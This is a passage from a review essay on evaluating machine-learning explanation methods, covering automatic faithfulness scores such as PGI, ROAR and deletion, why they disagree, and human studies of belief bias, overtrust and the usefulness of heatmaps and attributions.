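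Planted answers allow a more direct test. Researchers generate data in which they know which features matter, then check whether an explanation finds them. The adversarial patches were a version of this. Haufe and colleagues describe others, including brain scans with artificial lesions and a set of gender-balanced texts. These benchmarks can expose suppressors, which removal scores cannot. Haufe and colleagues accept that artificial data can only partly validate a method, since nobody can reproduce every feature of real data. Knowing which pixels are informative also doesn't establish which ones the model uses. A network may detect a planted lesion by its edge alone, and an accurate explanation would then miss most of the lesion.

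Researchers can close that gap if they know both the model and the data, as with a model simple enough to read. They can then use the known explanation to test the scores themselves. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) did this with explanations that were perfectly faithful by construction. The explanations did not get a perfect result on any of the four scores tested. Two scores based on correlation, for which 1 would be perfect, averaged 0.79 and 0.78, and a third, based on disturbing regions of the image, indicated very low fidelity.

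### How much the scores disagree

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their scores into 41 groups. Many of these measure properties other than faithfulness, such as how short an explanation is or how little it changes when the input changes slightly. *OpenXAI* (2022), a software benchmark, provides 22 scores, eight of them for faithfulness. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that automatic evaluation dominates the literature, although good scores do not always mean that an explanation is correct or useful. In one experiment Stefanowski cites, rule-based explanation methods failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew.

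Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether different scores select the same explanations. The researchers, who worked at the bank Capital One, used one artificial and four public tabular datasets. For each dataset they trained a linear model and a small neural network, and explained both with Deep SHAP, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, using four baselines for each method. They added random numbers as a deliberately bad explanation and, for the linear models, the true contributions as a good one. Then they ranked all the explanations by three scores:

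- **PGI** (prediction gap on important features) disturbs the top $k$ features slightly and measures the change in the output.
- **Ablation** disturbs the features in order of importance and measures how fast the model's performance declines.
- **Bottleneck distance** compares the overall shape of a set of explanations with the shapes of the other sets, and prefers the set most like the rest.

The rankings showed little agreement on either linear models or networks. To find out which score was at fault, Barr and colleagues started from the true explanations of the artificial data and assigned a growing share of them to the wrong cases. A good score should worsen steadily as that share grows, but only ablation did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations were wrong, and PGI went up and down. The result for bottleneck distance is unsurprising because it rewards agreement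 with other explanations, so a good explanation scores badly when most of the others are bad.

PGI also depended heavily on its settings. With Integrated Gradients on a dataset of spam emails, one baseline had the best PGI for $k$ up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third after that. With one common type of noise, random numbers scored better on PGI than a real explanation. Just as providers can choose among explanation methods, somebody who wants a particular method to win can look for the score and the value of $k$ that make it win. Haufe and colleagues mention that critics have already warned about this.

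Later results for language models look similar. Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and researchers have several tests of whether such explanations are faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of these tests to the same explanations from four models. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the tests disagreed on 48 percent of the explanations on average, ranging from 36 percent for Mistral-7B to 54 percent for Llama-70B. Two unrelated tests that each passed half of the explanations would disagree on 50 percent.

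Scores for circuits, the small parts of a network that researchers believe produce a particular behaviour, have the same weakness. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and seeing whether the model can still do the task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues list six ways these experiments differ and show, using three published circuits, that the scores are highly sensitive to these details.

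### How defenders reply

Some researchers respond by using more scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend testing a method with several and reporting where they conflict, since the best method by one score is often the worst by another. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommends repeating each score with several fillers, and *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) combines rankings from many settings into one. These steps make it harder to pick a convenient result. But a combined ranking, like an average of explanations, cannot correct an error that the scores share, such as a bias toward compact heatmaps.

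Another response is to test the scores themselves and keep the good ones. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), Chan and colleagues define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. They acknowledge a paradox: calculating this probability requires pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, but an agreed way of knowing that would make the score unnecessary. They therefore use pairs in which one explanation is very likely to be more faithful, such as a real explanation and a random one. This test can eliminate bad scores, but it is weaker evidence of whether a score can separate two serious methods, which is what a manufacturer choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients needs to know.

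Defenders also point out that testing explanations with people is worse. Nauta and colleagues collect complaints that user studies are expensive and hard to replicate, often rely on poorly paid online workers, and favour simple explanations that match what people expect. Dembinsky and colleagues are more moderate. They accept tests with people as the best way to find out whether explanations help people, but want automatic scores for faithfulness, which people cannot judge. Similarly, Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities that each need their own evaluation. On this view, a faithfulness score doesn't have to predict what people can do with an explanation.

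In the most developed reply, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because they test different claims, and that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify which claim it makes. A list of features might mean that the decision depended on them, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they were enough to produce it, which sufficiency tests. An attribution might predict how the output will change when the input changes, which infidelity tests. Evaluators should therefore choose the score that tests what the explanation will be used to assert, rather than look for one score that suits every explanation.

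Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons. Their method groups related features into factors, uses Shapley values to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a particular correlation test. The official guidance supports part of the choice, since one of its examples compares the applicant with people who only just passed. It also forbids lenders to omit any principal reason. But it does not prescribe a method, and Shanklin and colleagues find that some of the procedure's mathematical choices still lack a justification.

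The choice between sufficiency and comprehensiveness can depend on what a notice is for. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5, and its notice to the applicant with a bankruptcy, a court judgment and high debt has room for two reasons. The notice that does best on sufficiency names the bankruptcy and the debt, because these two alone reproduce the full score of 0.9. The notice that does best on comprehensiveness names the bankruptcy and the judgment, because without them the score falls to 0.3. An applicant who resolved the bankruptcy and the debt would still score 0.6 and be refused again, while one who resolved the bankruptcy and the judgment would get the loan. If the notice is meant to tell people what to put right, comprehensiveness is the better test here.

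This reply explains the disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well. It does not explain the favourable scores that PGI gives random numbers and ROAR gives rectangles, which are faults however one interprets an explanation. It also leaves open who decides what an explanation is for. A lender that can choose the purpose after seeing the results can still pick the score that suits it, so a regulator would have to set the purpose, the score and the filler beforehand.

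## Psychological bias in human judgements of explanations

Automatic scores have serious faults, but many of the researchers who use them think that asking people would be worse. Their main reason is an argument about plausibility:

1. People approve of an explanation when it gives reasons that they find convincing.
2. A model may have made its prediction for quite different reasons.
3. If it did, people will tend to reject a faithful explanation, and they may approve of an unfaithful one.
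4. Approval is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

In the first section's example, a classifier sorted posts about Christianity and atheism, and LIME's explanation of one post highlighted words from the message headers. Suppose a second method had highlighted "God" and "belief" instead. If the classifier relied on the headers, LIME's explanation was faithful and the other one was false. Yet the false explanation gives the reasons a person would give, and because the classifier is usually right, its predictions would not make anyone suspicious. A panel asked to pick the better explanation by eye would probably pick the false one, much as many of Krishna and colleagues' participants settled conflicts between explanations by intuition.

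### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017) gave an early version of this argument in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman calls a method descriptive if its explanations match the model as closely as their format allows. If the format is a decision tree with fewer than ten levels, for example, no other tree of that size would match the model better. A persuasive method gives up some of that accuracy to suit its readers, perhaps by making the explanation shorter or closer to what they expect. This need not be dishonest, because a tree with 40 levels has to be simplified before anyone can understand it.

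When researchers score explanation methods by how people react to them, a method can improve its score by more closely matching readers' mistaken ideas of how the model works. Journals publish the methods that score well and other researchers copy them, so the field gradually adapts its methods to the quirks that human judges share. Herman's paper describes how such a bias could build up, but it contains no experiment showing that it has.

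Herman suggests two remedies. One is to work in two steps: first produce the most accurate explanation possible and check it by computation, then simplify it for the reader. If the simplification cuts a tree from 40 levels to 10, a researcher can measure how much accuracy that cost. The other remedy is to write the reader's expectations into the method's objective, with a term such as

$$C \sum_i \big(y_{\text{user}}(x_i) - \hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)\big)^2$$

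where $y_{\text{user}}(x_i)$ is the output that the user expects for case $i$, $\hat{y}_{\text{expl}}(x_i)$ is the output that the explanation predicts, and $C$, between 0 and 1, is how far the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. A program that minimises this term will pull the explanation towards the user's beliefs. That doesn't remove the bias, but it turns it into a setting that others can see and change. Herman acknowledges that finding out what users believe is expensive, and that any trait the researchers leave out will go on distorting the results.

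Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out tests that use answers people prepare in advance, such as a list of the words a good explanation should highlight. These answers record how a person would do the task, but an explanation must also be right about the model's mistakes.

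The paper illustrates the stakes with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of it. Such explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a text generator to imitate explanations that people have written, with no guarantee that its output matches how the model actually made its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg's reason for the rule is too broad a claim about what people can know. A researcher who has planted a shortcut in a model knows one thing that a faithful explanation must mention, even without understanding the rest of the model. Anyone with access to the model can also change an input and see how the output changes. But neither involves judging whether an explanation looks right, so the rule still applies to that practice, which it was written for.

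### When approval is misleading

People's approval can help show whether an explanation is faithful, but Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that this depends on the model. If a model works sensibly, a faithful explanation will look sensible and an unfaithful one usually won't. If the model relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd, while an unfaithful one could look either sensible or absurd.

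Suppose that 100 networks recognise animals in photos, and that 80 rely on the animal while 20 rely on the background. A perfectly faithful explanation method will produce heatmaps that highlight the animal for only the first 80. A method that picks pixels at random will highlight the animal for none of the networks, and a method that traces the animal's outline without using the network will highlight it for all 100. People who approve of heatmaps that highlight the animal will correctly prefer the faithful method to the random one, but they will rank the outline tracer first. Human approval can therefore rule out methods that produce meaningless heatmaps, but it is a poor way to choose between methods whose heatmaps all look plausible.

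Wang and Wang show how far a score based on plausibility can fall without any loss of faithfulness. They used a linear model that classifies handwritten digits, for which the weight times the pixel value gives each pixel's exact contribution. They changed the weight of the top left pixel for every digit so that this pixel always had the largest attribution. This raised all ten digits' scores by the same amount, so the model's answers and its 79.51 percent accuracy did not change. But the explanations' score fell from 100 percent to 0 on the Pointing Game, a common test of whether the pixel with the largest attribution lies inside a box around the object.

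The example is slightly unfair to the Pointing Game. The corner pixel doesn't affect which digit the model picks, so someone asking why the model read a 7 and not a 1 would be right to ignore that pixel.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They altered photographs, by amounts too small for a person to see, until an untrained network with random weights classified 99.96 percent of them correctly. A trained network of the same design classified 72.2 percent of the original photographs correctly. The heatmap method Grad-CAM picked out the objects for the trained network but not for the untrained one. A human judge would mark Grad-CAM down for the untrained network's heatmaps, although that network had never learned to recognise objects. This shows that looking bad is weak evidence against a heatmap, though it doesn't prove that the untrained network's heatmaps were faithful.

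### Belief bias

Experiments support the argument's first premise, which is a claim about psychology. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both arguments are logically valid, but people reject the one about birds more often because they know that birds fly. Psychologists call this tendency to judge reasoning by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes "belief bias". Time pressure makes it worse, which matters here because many studies of explanations use online workers, who earn more per hour if they hurry.

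González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, examined how belief bias affects forward simulation. They used two language models that answer a question by selecting a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. The good model was right about 75 percent of the time. The bad model, trained to select the first occurrence of the question's last word in the passage, was right about 15 percent of the time. If the question is when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, the bad model should answer "recorded". Participants who answer the question themselves, instead of predicting the model's answer, will often match the good model but rarely the bad one.

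The researchers recruited 123 online workers, who answered 35 questions each. Some saw no explanation. For others, the program highlighted the words with the highest attributions, according to either the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Participants marked the phrase they expected the model to select and then saw its actual answer, so they could learn as they went along. The analysis leaves out each person's first 15 questions as training. In half of the conditions, the passages included an extra sentence designed to mislead models but not people. The table shows how often participants' answers matched the model's:

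| Model and passages | No explanation | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 79% | 84% |
| Good model, misleading sentence added | 38% | 49% | 52% |
| Bad model, ordinary passages | 16% | 69% | 58% |
| Bad model, misleading sentence added | 12% | 72% | 63% |

Most earlier studies tested only a good model on ordinary data, as in the first row, and that evidence would favor Integrated Gradients. But with the bad model, the plain gradient is ahead by 9 to 11 points.

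The participants who had no explanation showed the clearest sign of belief bias. With the bad model and ordinary passages, they gave the correct answer 48 percent of the time and the model's answer only 16 percent of the time, even after seeing the model's answers to at least 15 questions.

The reversal between the two methods is harder to interpret, because the plain gradient may describe the bad model better, and Integrated Gradients the good one, whatever the participants believed. With the good model and ordinary passages, explanations also raised the share of participants' answers that were *correct* from 46 percent to 81 or 88 percent, so some people may have been reading the answer off the highlighted words. The experiment shows that the winning method can depend on which model the researchers test, but not that belief bias is the only reason.

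In a second experiment, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better in practice. When the choice was between the good and the bad model, they were right 89 percent of the time with the plain gradient and 95 percent with Integrated Gradients, a difference that could be due to chance. González and colleagues then replaced the bad model with a mediocre one, which scored about 20 points below the good model on the standard measure of accuracy. Participants were still right 85 percent of the time with the plain gradient, but only 52 percent with Integrated Gradients, which is close to chance.

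In this harder comparison, half of the comments from people who used Integrated Gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, against about 15 percent for the plain gradient. González and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients might still be the more faithful method. We would expect this complaint about an unfaithful explanation, but also about a faithful explanation of a network that uses irrelevant words.

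### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can also win people over, even when it doesn't match their beliefs, by giving them the satisfying feeling that they now understand. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that scientists and laypeople alike treat this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct, even though a bad explanation may produce it and a good one may not. Trout traces the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, which makes an outcome seem predictable once we know it. The philosopher Henk de Regt replied that understanding, in a practical sense, does matter for knowledge. People can easily feel that they understand a model, and that feeling is hard to verify. But if understanding a model means being able to predict what it will do, a researcher can test for it.

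The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, and then to explain how these work. After trying, people consistently lowered their ratings. Their initial overconfidence is known as the illusion of explanatory depth. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may well be subject to it too.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use Shapley values. Their participants, mostly without practical experience of AI, played private lenders on a loan platform. A random forest predicted each applicant's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 applications at a time in a kind of spreadsheet, with red cells for values that raised the risk and blue cells for values that lowered it. They could load new applications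 and try out invented ones. Then they wrote down how the model worked, took a test of eight questions, and saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the features:

| Stage | 107 people online | 40 people with a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
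| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In six of the test questions, participants placed the model's prediction in one of five ranges. In the other two, they picked the applicant with the highest or lowest predicted risk out of three. The online group got 2.66 questions right on average and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Participants had learned something from the explanations and the practice, but much less than their ratings suggested. In the online group, 72 percent of participants ended with a lower rating than they had given after exploring the explanations.

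Ratings in the online group fell mostly after people saw their test scores, and anyone who gets a third of a test right is likely to rate their own understanding lower. In the moderated group, ratings also fell when people tried to put the model's behaviour into words, which is closer to the original illusion. The study had no group that took the test without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations raised scores. But someone who evaluated the interface with only the second-stage questionnaire would have reported that it improved understanding, without knowing the test scores.

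### Explanations that carry no information

If people respond to the feeling of having received an explanation, an empty one might satisfy them as well as a real one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested this on 189 people in the United States. Participants chose the age at which somebody should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to get the most money over a lifetime. They practised on ten cases and were then tested on ten more without help.

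During practice, one group of 63 people saw only the correct claiming ages. A second group also saw explanations that gave a reason, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The third group saw explanations called "placebic", after the placebo. One was that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run, which restates the answer.

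| Group | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Correct ages only | 2.87 years |
| Empty explanations | 3.05 years |
| Explanations with reasons | 2.52 years |

People who got reasons did significantly better than people who got empty explanations. They also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups, although their advantage over the group without explanations, measured in years, was not quite significant. The empty explanations had no measurable benefit.

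Only one of three ratings supports the paper's summary that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying. Satisfaction with the computer agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, a result that only just reached significance. Two of the three statements behind this rating were about enjoying the agent, not about how well it explained things. When participants rated how much the explanations had helped them, the researchers could not show either a difference or a match. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the empty explanations also didn't make people more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did.

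People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), but satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to errors (−0.07). Asking people whether an explanation helped may therefore be better than asking whether they liked it. The study is about learning a task from explanations that the researchers wrote, so it cannot show whether people would notice an unfaithful attribution.

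### Overtrust among data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and other machine learning practitioners at a large technology company a census dataset, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Some got SHAP, and the others got a generalized additive model, which is simple enough that a chart can show the effect of each feature separately. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they changed the age of 10 percent of the high earners to 38, as can happen when somebody fills in missing values with the average.

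The participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average. Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about age, although the charts had an obvious spike at 38. One participant who saw the spike said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. Some said they trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

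The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people rated the explanations as no less reasonable than the others did, but they had significantly less confidence in the model. On the whole, participants were still willing to deploy the model, and only 18 percent rated it as unready. When asked what the scores in a chart of a single prediction represented, 5.6 percent answered accurately.

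This result does not fit the first premise of the argument from plausibility very well. If people reject explanations that conflict with their own reasons, participants should have rated the scrambled charts lower. Instead, they seem to have accepted the charts as accurate and blamed the model, which would have been correct if the charts had been real. Overtrust can thus lead people to accept a strange explanation that belief bias could lead them to reject. That makes approval even harder to interpret, because a researcher cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction.

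Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer were less willing to deploy the model, and so were those who read the charts more accurately. Participants also read the simpler model's charts more accurately than those from SHAP. In a follow-up, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or overtrusted explanation tools.

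### Two errors that experts can make

Experts in the subject matter, such as doctors, have knowledge that a data scientist lacks. A radiologist will probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if the explanation highlights tissue that the radiologist also considers suspicious. Haufe and colleagues think that this kind of check can fail in two ways:

- An expert may reject a true explanation because it is new. A model can use a statistical pattern that nobody has discovered yet, and its explanation will then look like a mistake.
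- An expert may accept a false explanation because it is familiar. Some of what experts believe rests on weak evidence, and an explanation that repeats such a belief will look right.

Which error is worse depends on how the explanation is used. The first is worse for a biologist who hopes to learn something new from a model, because the biologist would reject the explanations that would have been discoveries. If a hospital is deciding whether a model is safe, the second is worse, because the hospital would approve a faulty model.

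The two errors can also reinforce each other over time. Suppose a model uses age only to correct blood pressure readings, as in the suppressor variable example from the section on correctness. An attribution method will highlight age for patient after patient, since the model always uses it the same way. A doctor who sees this often enough may come to believe that age is itself a risk factor for the disease. The doctor will then approve of explanations that highlight age and distrust those that correctly leave it out.

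Haufe and colleagues cite research in which explanations did not improve people's decisions and people's trust in an AI system was unrelated to how well it performed. They read these results as signs of human bias, but the results could equally mean that the explanations were not very useful. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers would need explanations they already know to be good.

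### Controlling bias by design

Defenders of human evaluation can accept all of this evidence and still argue that experiments with people are possible. Researchers in other fields also study biased participants, and they design their experiments to account for the bias. González and colleagues consider human evaluation "of paramount importance". They recommend testing models of different quality, including some that behave in ways people would not expect, so that participants can't succeed by relying on what they already believe. They also suggest removing ambiguous questions and giving online workers a reason to be accurate instead of fast.

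They also suggest using an invented subject. In one study they cite, participants saw explanations of a system that recommended recipes and medicines to aliens. Nobody has beliefs about what is good for aliens, so belief bias is less likely to affect their judgements. However, this also removes the knowledge that real users would have. A doctor's beliefs about medicine will affect how they use an explanation in a hospital, and an experiment about aliens cannot show whether that effect is good or bad.

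Most of these controls depend on having an answer key. In forward simulation, the key is the model's output, so a researcher can see when participants give the correct answer instead of predicting the model's wrong one. If participants only report which explanation they prefer, the researcher can't tell a biased preference from a well-founded one, however carefully the instructions are written.

### Opinions and abilities

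The argument from plausibility is about whether people approve of an explanation, so it has less force against experiments that measure what people can do with one. In González and colleagues' first experiment, explanations of the bad model raised participants' success at predicting it from 16 percent to 58 or 69 percent. Participants used the explanations to learn the model's rule even though it was absurd. This should not have happened if people could benefit only from explanations that agree with their own reasoning.

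Jacovi and Goldberg anticipated that evaluations would move from asking people's opinions of explanations to measuring how well people perform with them, and they rejected performance as a test of faithfulness. They imagine a system that helps people judge whether a model's answers are right. Its explanations highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users will trust the model more when they see the sensible-looking words, so they will make better decisions even though every attribution is made up.

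The trick can also defeat forward simulation. Suppose the questions have yes or no answers and a participant knows the correct one. The participant can then predict that the model answered correctly when the highlights are words and incorrectly when they are punctuation marks. Once participants notice this pattern, they will predict the model's answers perfectly from explanations that contain no true information about which words it used. Counterfactual simulation is harder to cheat, because random highlights will not help participants judge whether the output would change without a certain word.

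So a performance test measures whether an explanation is useful, and a useful explanation is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that usefulness is worth measuring for some purposes. Their example is deliberately extreme, and the gap between usefulness and faithfulness matters more if real methods often leak information in this way.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a later paper by the same researchers, makes an argument for the human-centric side. It examines systems in which one network selects some words from a text and a second network classifies the text from those words alone. The first network may have already made the decision and encoded it in its selection, for instance by selecting commas for one class and full stops for another. Yet many researchers count the selected words as a faithful explanation,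 because the second network receives no other input.

To see whether such a code was possible, they trained a separate program to guess a system's decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it guessed one system's decisions correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This doesn't prove that the system used the positions. But a person reading the selected words will assume that their meaning mattered, and that assumption could be wrong even though the explanation is faithful by the usual standard. A score computed from the model alone cannot detect this error, because it lies in what the reader concludes.

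### The biases of researchers

Automatic scores still depend on human judgement, since somebody has to choose the score. Wang and Wang observe that many scores first appeared in papers introducing a new explanation method, where they were used to show the method's advantages. Haufe and colleagues add that a method's designers also decide which experiments to run and report, so its apparent strengths may be coincidental. These choices allow the same wishful thinking that critics find in users.

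Herman's argument about copying also applies to computed scores. If journals favour the methods that score best on ROAR, researchers will copy them, and the field will move towards compact heatmaps whether or not they are more faithful.

Removal scores are still easier to recheck than human judgements. Another laboratory can easily rerun a removal score with a different filler and see how the original choice affected the result. Repeating Kaur and colleagues' survey would mean finding another 197 people with machine learning experience and asking each for about 44 minutes. However, Kaur and colleagues publicly registered eight outcomes and their planned comparisons before they analysed any data, which kept them from picking the most striking results afterwards. A laboratory that tests its own explanation method could likewise register its choice of score, filler and number of features in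 advance.

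## Tests of whether automatic scores predict what people can do with explanations

A removal score may be easy to recheck, but it does not show whether explanations with good scores help anyone. Supporters of human-centric evaluation argue that a test of explanations should show exactly this:

1. People want explanations in order to do something with them, such as catching a model's mistakes or choosing a treatment.
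2. What somebody can do with an explanation depends partly on what they notice and what they already know.
3. A score computed from the model alone contains no information about the person.
4. A good score is therefore evidence of usefulness only if experiments have shown that people do better with higher-scoring explanations.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second step with an extreme case. A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use it to predict what the network will do.

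The argument's first step does not apply to a refused loan applicant who only wants a true reason. The argument is stronger against using the best deletion score to choose a method for doctors or loan officers.

### Ratings, predictions and decisions

Experiments with people measure three different things. In rating studies, people give their opinions of explanations. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output. In decision tasks, they answer a question about the world, such as whether a patient is ill, and the researcher checks the answer against the truth.

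Suppose a network calls any animal on snow a husky. A participant sees a wolf on snow, with a heatmap that highlights the snow. The participant may rate the heatmap poorly, because snow is a bad reason to call an animal a husky. In forward simulation, where the participant predicts the network's answer, the heatmap helps because the right answer is "husky". In a decision task, where the participant identifies the animal, the right answer is "wolf", which the participant may be able to see without any heatmap. A heatmap that traced the animal's outline would probably get a better rating but make forward simulation harder. So a score that predicts one of these results may not predict the others.

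### Decision tasks

Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, showed the same partly hidden faces to people and to a network that classified faces as angry or happy. The researchers ranked the pixels of each photograph with the plain gradient, guided backpropagation or layer-wise relevance propagation, and hid all but the top-ranked ones. Sixty-two online workers saw each face with 5 percent of its pixels visible, then with more and more up to 60 percent, and at each step chose an emotion or "I don't know". The automatic score was the network's accuracy on partly hidden faces.

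People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with the plain gradient, and the difference was clearest when about 15 percent of the pixels were visible. The network's accuracy produced no clear ranking of the three methods.

This is weak evidence against automatic scores in general, because the network barely worked. It classified 59 percent of the 114 available faces correctly. Since 69 of the faces were happy, always answering "happy" would have been right 61 percent of the time. It would be hard to tell good explanations from bad ones by the accuracy of such a network. The human ranking is also hard to interpret, because guided backpropagation tends to pick out edges, which help people recognise a face whatever the network has learned.

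When the network was wrong, people who saw guided backpropagation also gave its wrong answer more often. Biessmann and Refiano see this as a sign that intuitive explanations lead people to repeat a model's mistakes. But those who saw guided backpropagation chose "I don't know" less often, so they may have just given more answers, both right and wrong.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, used a task closer to everyday work with AI. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Most also saw an explanation. One group got heatmaps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without consulting the network, and another got the three most similar training images with the same label. The table shows how often participants were right, for photographs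 of everything in ImageNet and for photographs of dog breeds:

| Explanation | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dogs, people who saw either Extremal Perturbation heatmaps or similar images did significantly worse than people who saw no explanation. These results come from a deliberately hard set of photographs, two thirds of which had the wrong label. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than any group was on dogs.

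Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results to match how often each kind of natural photograph occurs in practice. After reweighting, people judging ImageNet photographs were right 84.8 percent of the time without explanations and up to 88.8 percent with heatmaps. The heatmaps made without the network also helped, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

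The study compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores, including the Pointing Game, and found that they correlated poorly. All three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. This makes them measures of plausibility, so the poor correlations are not evidence against removal scores.

### Forward simulation

Colin and colleagues did test a removal score. Their participants saw five images with a network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and repeated this twice with other images. The researchers hid the explanations during the test. This prevents the trick that Jacovi and Goldberg described, in which the highlights give away the answer. The usefulness score compares people who trained with explanations to people who trained without them:

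$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{share of correct predictions after training with explanations}}{\text{share of correct predictions after training without them}}$$

They ran the experiment with 1,150 online workers and three networks. One network told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the utility averaged over the three rounds:

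| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 82 percent of the network's answers for huskies and wolves, compared with 62 percent for people who trained without explanations. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and wolves but tied for the most useful for leaves. No method helped people predict the network's answers for foxes.

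Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. However, the study compared only six methods for each network, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. Picard and colleagues later showed that deletion scores also depend on what replaces the removed pixels, so a different replacement might have changed the result.

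Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image influence a network but not which features of those parts matter. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both species, the participant still does not know whether the network responds to the ears' length, shape or colour. Heatmaps also helped less when a program that imitates human judgements of similarity rated the two classes' highlighted regions as more alike, which supports this explanation. If so, a heatmap can be perfectly faithful and still leave out what the user needs.

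The study also answers the complaint that tests with people cost too much. Evaluating one more method cost about $50 per scenario.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) combined ratings, tests of ability and seven automatic scores. Each of the 166 participants, all with a degree, worked with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 kinds of object, they saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated the share of such photographs that the network would classify correctly, and picked which of six more photographs it would get right.

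Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME. Grad-CAM was significantly better than the other two, but guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven automatic scores.

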